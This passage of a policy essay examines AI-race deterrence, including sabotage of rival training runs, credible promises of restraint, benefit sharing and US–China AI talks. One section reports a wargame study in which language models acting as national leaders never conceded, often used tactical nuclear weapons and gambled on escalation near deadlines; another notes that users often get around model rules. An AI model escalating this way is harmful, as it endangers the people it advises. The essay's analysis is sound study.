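The remaining gamble is to attack the rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the threat of attack already restrains the leading powers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear-age mutual assured destruction. A worried state could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt a rival's training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its power and cooling systems, and finally fire missiles at its data centres. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles, but construction could take three to five times as long, and hackers or disloyal staff could still sabotage it.

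In this theory, the laggard's desperation helps keep the peace. The leader does not seek a monopoly because it expects others to sabotage the attempt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar standoff, in which a state may sabotage a rival's project because it fears either that the rival will succeed or that the rival will build an AI nobody can control. An off-ramp based on a promise of restraint would address only the first fear.

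Critics doubt that the threat would work. Rendall and colleagues cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's April 2025 article, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, when they argue that neither the United States nor China is likely to go to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. In the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, that intelligence on the other side's progress would be too unreliable to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for striking.

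Two other RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash, studied what would make an attack more or less likely in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Burdette's estimate at the low end of the published range and that of Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. The newsletter Import AI summarises the RAND answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Experts therefore face an awkward choice about whether to explain to officials what AI might do, because officials who understand this can prepare for it but may also find an attack more tempting.

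China's leaders may not hold that belief. Delaney reviewed the debate in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. According to the paper, China will probably be able to follow American technical progress closely, but its influential figures appear more likely than America's to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

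Powell's condition for preventive war helps to distinguish between levels of escalation. If one of two evenly matched states expects its chance of winning a war to fall from 50 percent to zero, attacking makes sense only if the war would destroy less than a third of what is at stake. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that. Secret sabotage might destroy very little, so it is the easiest kind of attack to justify, as long as it stays secret or the victim chooses not to escalate.

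The critics are therefore more persuasive about missiles than about hacking. The risk of open war could still grow. Rendall and colleagues think states might accept a danger like that of the Cuban missile crisis if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also warn that an AI race could make war over Taiwan more likely, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

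### What the leading state could promise

Patell and Guest ask how the United States might persuade other countries that it would not use an AI advantage to threaten their survival ("trampling"). They assume only that other governments may fear such an advantage, not that it is possible.

Ordinary promises of restraint may fail for two reasons. The "power shift" problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might not restrain it after AI had multiplied its wealth and power. The "type shift" problem is that intentions change. A president may sincerely promise restraint, but a successor, or the same president with far more power, may want something else.

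The mathematics in their appendix is simple. An aggressive state with a decisive advantage gains *V* by using it. If breaking its promise would cost it *m*, it keeps the promise only when

m ≥ V.

A penalty can deter an attack only if it depends on what the state does later. Money spent in advance is gone either way. A state that has already spent *m* gets *V* − *m* if it attacks and −*m* if it does not, so attacking always looks better. An aggressive state would therefore willingly pay for an expensive gesture of goodwill that gives it time to finish the weapon.

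States that fear losing an AI race face a harder problem than the assurance dilemma Pauly studied, in which a stronger threat makes the coercer's promise of restraint less believable. Muammar Gaddafi feared that a coercer might break its promise. A state whose rival has a decisive advantage also fears that nobody could punish the rival for doing so.

Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, since each would be weak alone.

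| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Limit that Patell and Guest admit |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Gives repeated evidence of American aims | Talk costs little |
| Writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow | Models would refuse to help attack another state | Users often get around such rules |
| Limits built into AI chips | Models would lack the most threatening abilities | The technology may take several years, and ordinary research could still produce weapons |
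| A stronger role for Congress in starting wars and covert action | A president would pay a higher political price | A short attack without soldiers might escape the legal definition of war |
| Keeping American AI chips in another country | The host could seize or destroy them after an attack | The United States might take them back by force |
| Weapons that fire only in reply to an attack | A first strike with them would be impossible | They must form much of the arsenal, and either side might fool the sensors |
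| Automatic shutdown of key American assets after a first strike | Punishment would not depend on anyone's courage | A false alarm could be disastrous |

The last three are speculative. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today, and they are not sure that it should. They also warn that some measures could backfire. For example, other governments might infer from new rules for AI-designed weapons that such weapons were coming.

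A promise from Washington might also have to cover private companies. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. A Chinese official who thinks this way will feel no safer if a company, rather than the government, owns the most capable systems.

In the hardest case, a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. Patell and Guest doubt that these measures could completely reassure such a rival, but they are more hopeful when the rival is unsure. Suppose a government would lose 100 if the United States trampled it and 30 if it attacked first, and assume for now that its attack would certainly work. It should attack if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 30%. Say it sees a 60% chance that a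 decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it. Multiplied together, these give a 34% chance of being trampled, so it attacks. If American promises lower the last figure from 80% to 60%, the chance of being trampled falls to 25% and it waits.

The same promises fail if the government becomes certain about the technology and about who will win, because the chance of being trampled is then 60%, twice what would justify an attack. A leading state should therefore start reassuring its rivals early, while they are still unsure. Doubts about whether sabotage would work also discourage an attack. If an attack had only an even chance of stopping the project, it would make sense only if the government put the chance of being trampled above 60%.

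### Face, secrecy and vague terms

A government that wants to slow an AI project can say that its engineers found the system unsafe, which is a better excuse than most governments have when they back down. In survey experiments about American presidents, citing new information to justify backing down reduced disapproval, and the claim that the AI system is unsafe might well be true.

An open threat would weaken that excuse. Chinese respondents disapproved of an imaginary leader who backed down under American military threats, and MAIM depends on such threats, because Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge. Talk of a race also makes it harder to back down. Donald Trump's proclamation that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" makes second place sound like defeat. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence but think it may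 feel compelled to if Americans keep describing the competition as a race. Washington would give up almost nothing by dropping this language, though doing so would help a government that fears for its country's survival much less than it would help one that fears embarrassment.

The secret deal in 1962 worked partly because Khrushchev could check that the Jupiter missiles had left Turkey. A secret promise to stop training an AI gives a rival nothing comparable to check. Patell and Guest explain that the rival would have to know that the systems it knows about cannot or will not help to attack it, and that no others exist. Ruling out a hidden project might require tracking large numbers of chips across a whole country, which would be hard to do without many people noticing.

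Secrecy could still limit the damage from sabotage. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the victim may not notice a quiet attack or may choose to say nothing, as Washington did about Soviet pilots in Korea. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it conflicts with their theory of deterrence because a government that blames a software fault learns nothing about its rival's resolve. A government that suspects sabotage after every fault may also retaliate against a country that did nothing.

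Vague wording is riskier with AI than it was in the Hainan letter, which described something that had already happened. A ban on "destabilising" AI projects would leave each government to decide every day whether its own work was allowed, as the June 2026 memorandum left Iran and the United States to decide whether a tanker could pass. That disagreement surfaced within a week, when Iran struck a ship. A breach inside a data centre might stay hidden until it had produced a large lead, and if the lead was permanent, nobody could renegotiate. The main terms would have to specify which systems count, how much computing power each side may use and who may inspect it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having AI systems inspect each project and report only whether it complied, so neither side would have to reveal its secrets. They call the idea speculative, and both sides would first have to trust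 the inspector.

### Why small steps and outside guarantors may not be enough

Dividing an AI bargain into small steps may fail because one step could carry nearly all the value. If the leader gained a decisive advantage halfway through a five-year agreement, it would have no reason to complete the rest. Rapid progress also gives a lagging state less time to notice and respond, so the annual inspections that might suit a missile treaty could miss most of an AI breakthrough.

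An outside guarantor has a similar weakness. Qatar could not resist Washington over Iran's frozen money, and no country could make a state keep its promise if that state were stronger than all the others combined. A bad reputation would not restrain such a state much either, since it would hardly need anyone's cooperation.

The target's own nuclear weapons are a better guarantee, if Fearon is right that they would survive. A state that can still destroy its enemy's cities does not have to trust its enemy's promises. The leading power could therefore reassure others by agreeing not to build systems that would threaten their deterrents, such as a complete missile defence. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 to preserve each other's deterrents. Governments can detect radars and interceptors more easily than what an AI has learned, although an AI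 that could track submarines would be harder to detect.

A lagging state can also prepare to survive coming second, which would give it less reason to gamble on winning. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, so that it can survive the arrival of advanced AI no matter who develops it first. The same advice would suit China equally well.

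Patell and Guest offer another reason for hope, which is that a decisive advantage might not last because other countries could catch up. The leader would then need to promise restraint only until they did, which is easier to believe than a promise of permanent restraint.

### A share in the benefits

The leading state could make losing less harmful by sharing the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, access to AI systems or part of the income. Roussel and colleagues found that a mutual pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks, because the loser has less to fear.

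Sharing the gains from winning can have a large effect on whether a lagging state works carefully. In an invented example, the lagging state has a 5% chance of winning the race if it works carefully. If it rushes, it runs a 15% risk of catastrophe and, if it avoids one, has a 20% chance of winning. Winning is worth 100, and losing is worth nothing unless the winner gives the loser a share. The table shows how large that share must be before the lagging state does better by working carefully.

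| How bad the state considers a catastrophe | Share needed if it receives the share either way | Share needed if rushing forfeits it |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than defeat | 44 | 13 |
| Worse than defeat by 50 | 17 | 5 |
| Worse than defeat by 80 | None | None |

Leaders who would rather die than be defeated (first row) need by far the biggest share. Persuading them that a catastrophe would be worse than second place could cut that share by more than half. The share can also be much smaller if it depends on good behaviour, but this requires some way of telling whether the state is rushing.

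Critics can object that such payments reward racing. If only countries with a frightening AI project receive a share, others have a reason to start one, and a state already racing has a reason to look more dangerous. Overly generous exits caused the same problem in the earlier example of a losing government. Patell and Guest raise a related worry about their own proposals, that if the United States could bind itself, it might come under pressure to make promises it should refuse.

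To avoid rewarding countries for starting dangerous projects, every country that accepts inspection could receive the same share of the benefits, including those that never had a project. Starting one would then earn nothing extra. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly in this way, by promising peaceful nuclear technology to members that forgo nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest also argue that the United States would benefit from offering reassurance, because a war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if it won. This is their answer to those who regard any reassurance as an undue concession.

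This reply deals with the objection about incentives better than the problem of trust. Sharing would cost the leader little once AI had made it enormously rich, but the trailing country would be relying on the leader's generosity after the race was over. The trailing country could ask for something in advance that it could keep. AI chips on its own soil would be the most useful, but they would also help it race. Medicines and cheap energy carry less risk for the leader, but the leader could cut off most of them later. The chips that Patell and Guest would place in a third country are a possible compromise, because the leader could keep using them remotely and the host could seize them if the leader broke its word.

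### Language models in a nuclear crisis

A government that asks an AI for advice while losing a crisis also needs to know whether the AI would ever recommend backing down. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested this in *AI Arms and Influence* with three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 21 games totalling 329 turns, the models played leaders of nuclear-armed states, each facing the other two and a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, truthfully or not, and secretly chose one of about thirty actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

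Eight of the actions were concessions, starting with a minimal one. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

In Payne's games, the models were much readier to escalate. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in most games. Threats rarely made opponents retreat, and they de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear-level actions whose aftermath Payne could track. One model, playing a copy of itself, wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide" would see that pressure worked. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they treat every concession as a disaster for their reputation.

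Under deadlines, GPT-5.2 did something close to gambling for resurrection. It was cautious in games without a time limit and lost all four that it played against other models, but it won six out of eight with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered a large nuclear campaign as defeat approached. One of the simulation's random accidents turned the campaign into all-out war.

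Payne's design left out much of what this kind of diplomacy depends on. As he describes the game, each side could announce an intention and choose an action, but any concession was one-sided rather than part of a bargain. There was no mediator to propose terms and no back channel for a secret trade like the one over the Jupiter missiles. Every game also produced a winner, which may have encouraged the models to play for victory. The deadlines came with different stories, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. In some prompts he told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, so it is less surprising that the models reasoned about closing windows.

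These models did not create a way out for themselves, and it is unclear whether they would have taken one that an opponent offered. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a US–China crisis, so the result may not be a fluke. Newer models have replaced all three and may behave differently. A useful next test would be to add a private offer, a face-saving explanation and a guarantee, one at a time, and see which of them a losing model accepts.

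### Where the US–China talks stand

American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. Two years later, at a summit in Beijing, the two governments agreed to try again. Former American officials told the *South China Morning Post* that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Beijing could presumably learn similar things about the United States. This would help if each side is exaggerating the other's lead, but hurt if each is underestimating it.

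In September 2026 the US and China held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). During Xi's state visit to the United States later that month, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). On 11 November Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the dialogue had begun.

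The incident channel could prevent a disaster that starts with a misunderstanding. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese network by accident, or a Chinese training run failed mysteriously, officials could ask what had happened before deciding that they were under attack. Kennedy and Khrushchev set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow in 1963 for much the same purpose. But the terms announced in September only commit the two countries to talk. They set no limit on what either may build and include no promise about what the winner of a race would do to the loser.

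The two governments used different names for their dialogue, according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese text calls it an "AI Dialogue" and the American text a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the term AI and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. The difference is harmless while officials are only exchanging views. But if they agreed to limit superintelligence, the limit could be read as covering either a handful of the most advanced projects or every chatbot in both countries.
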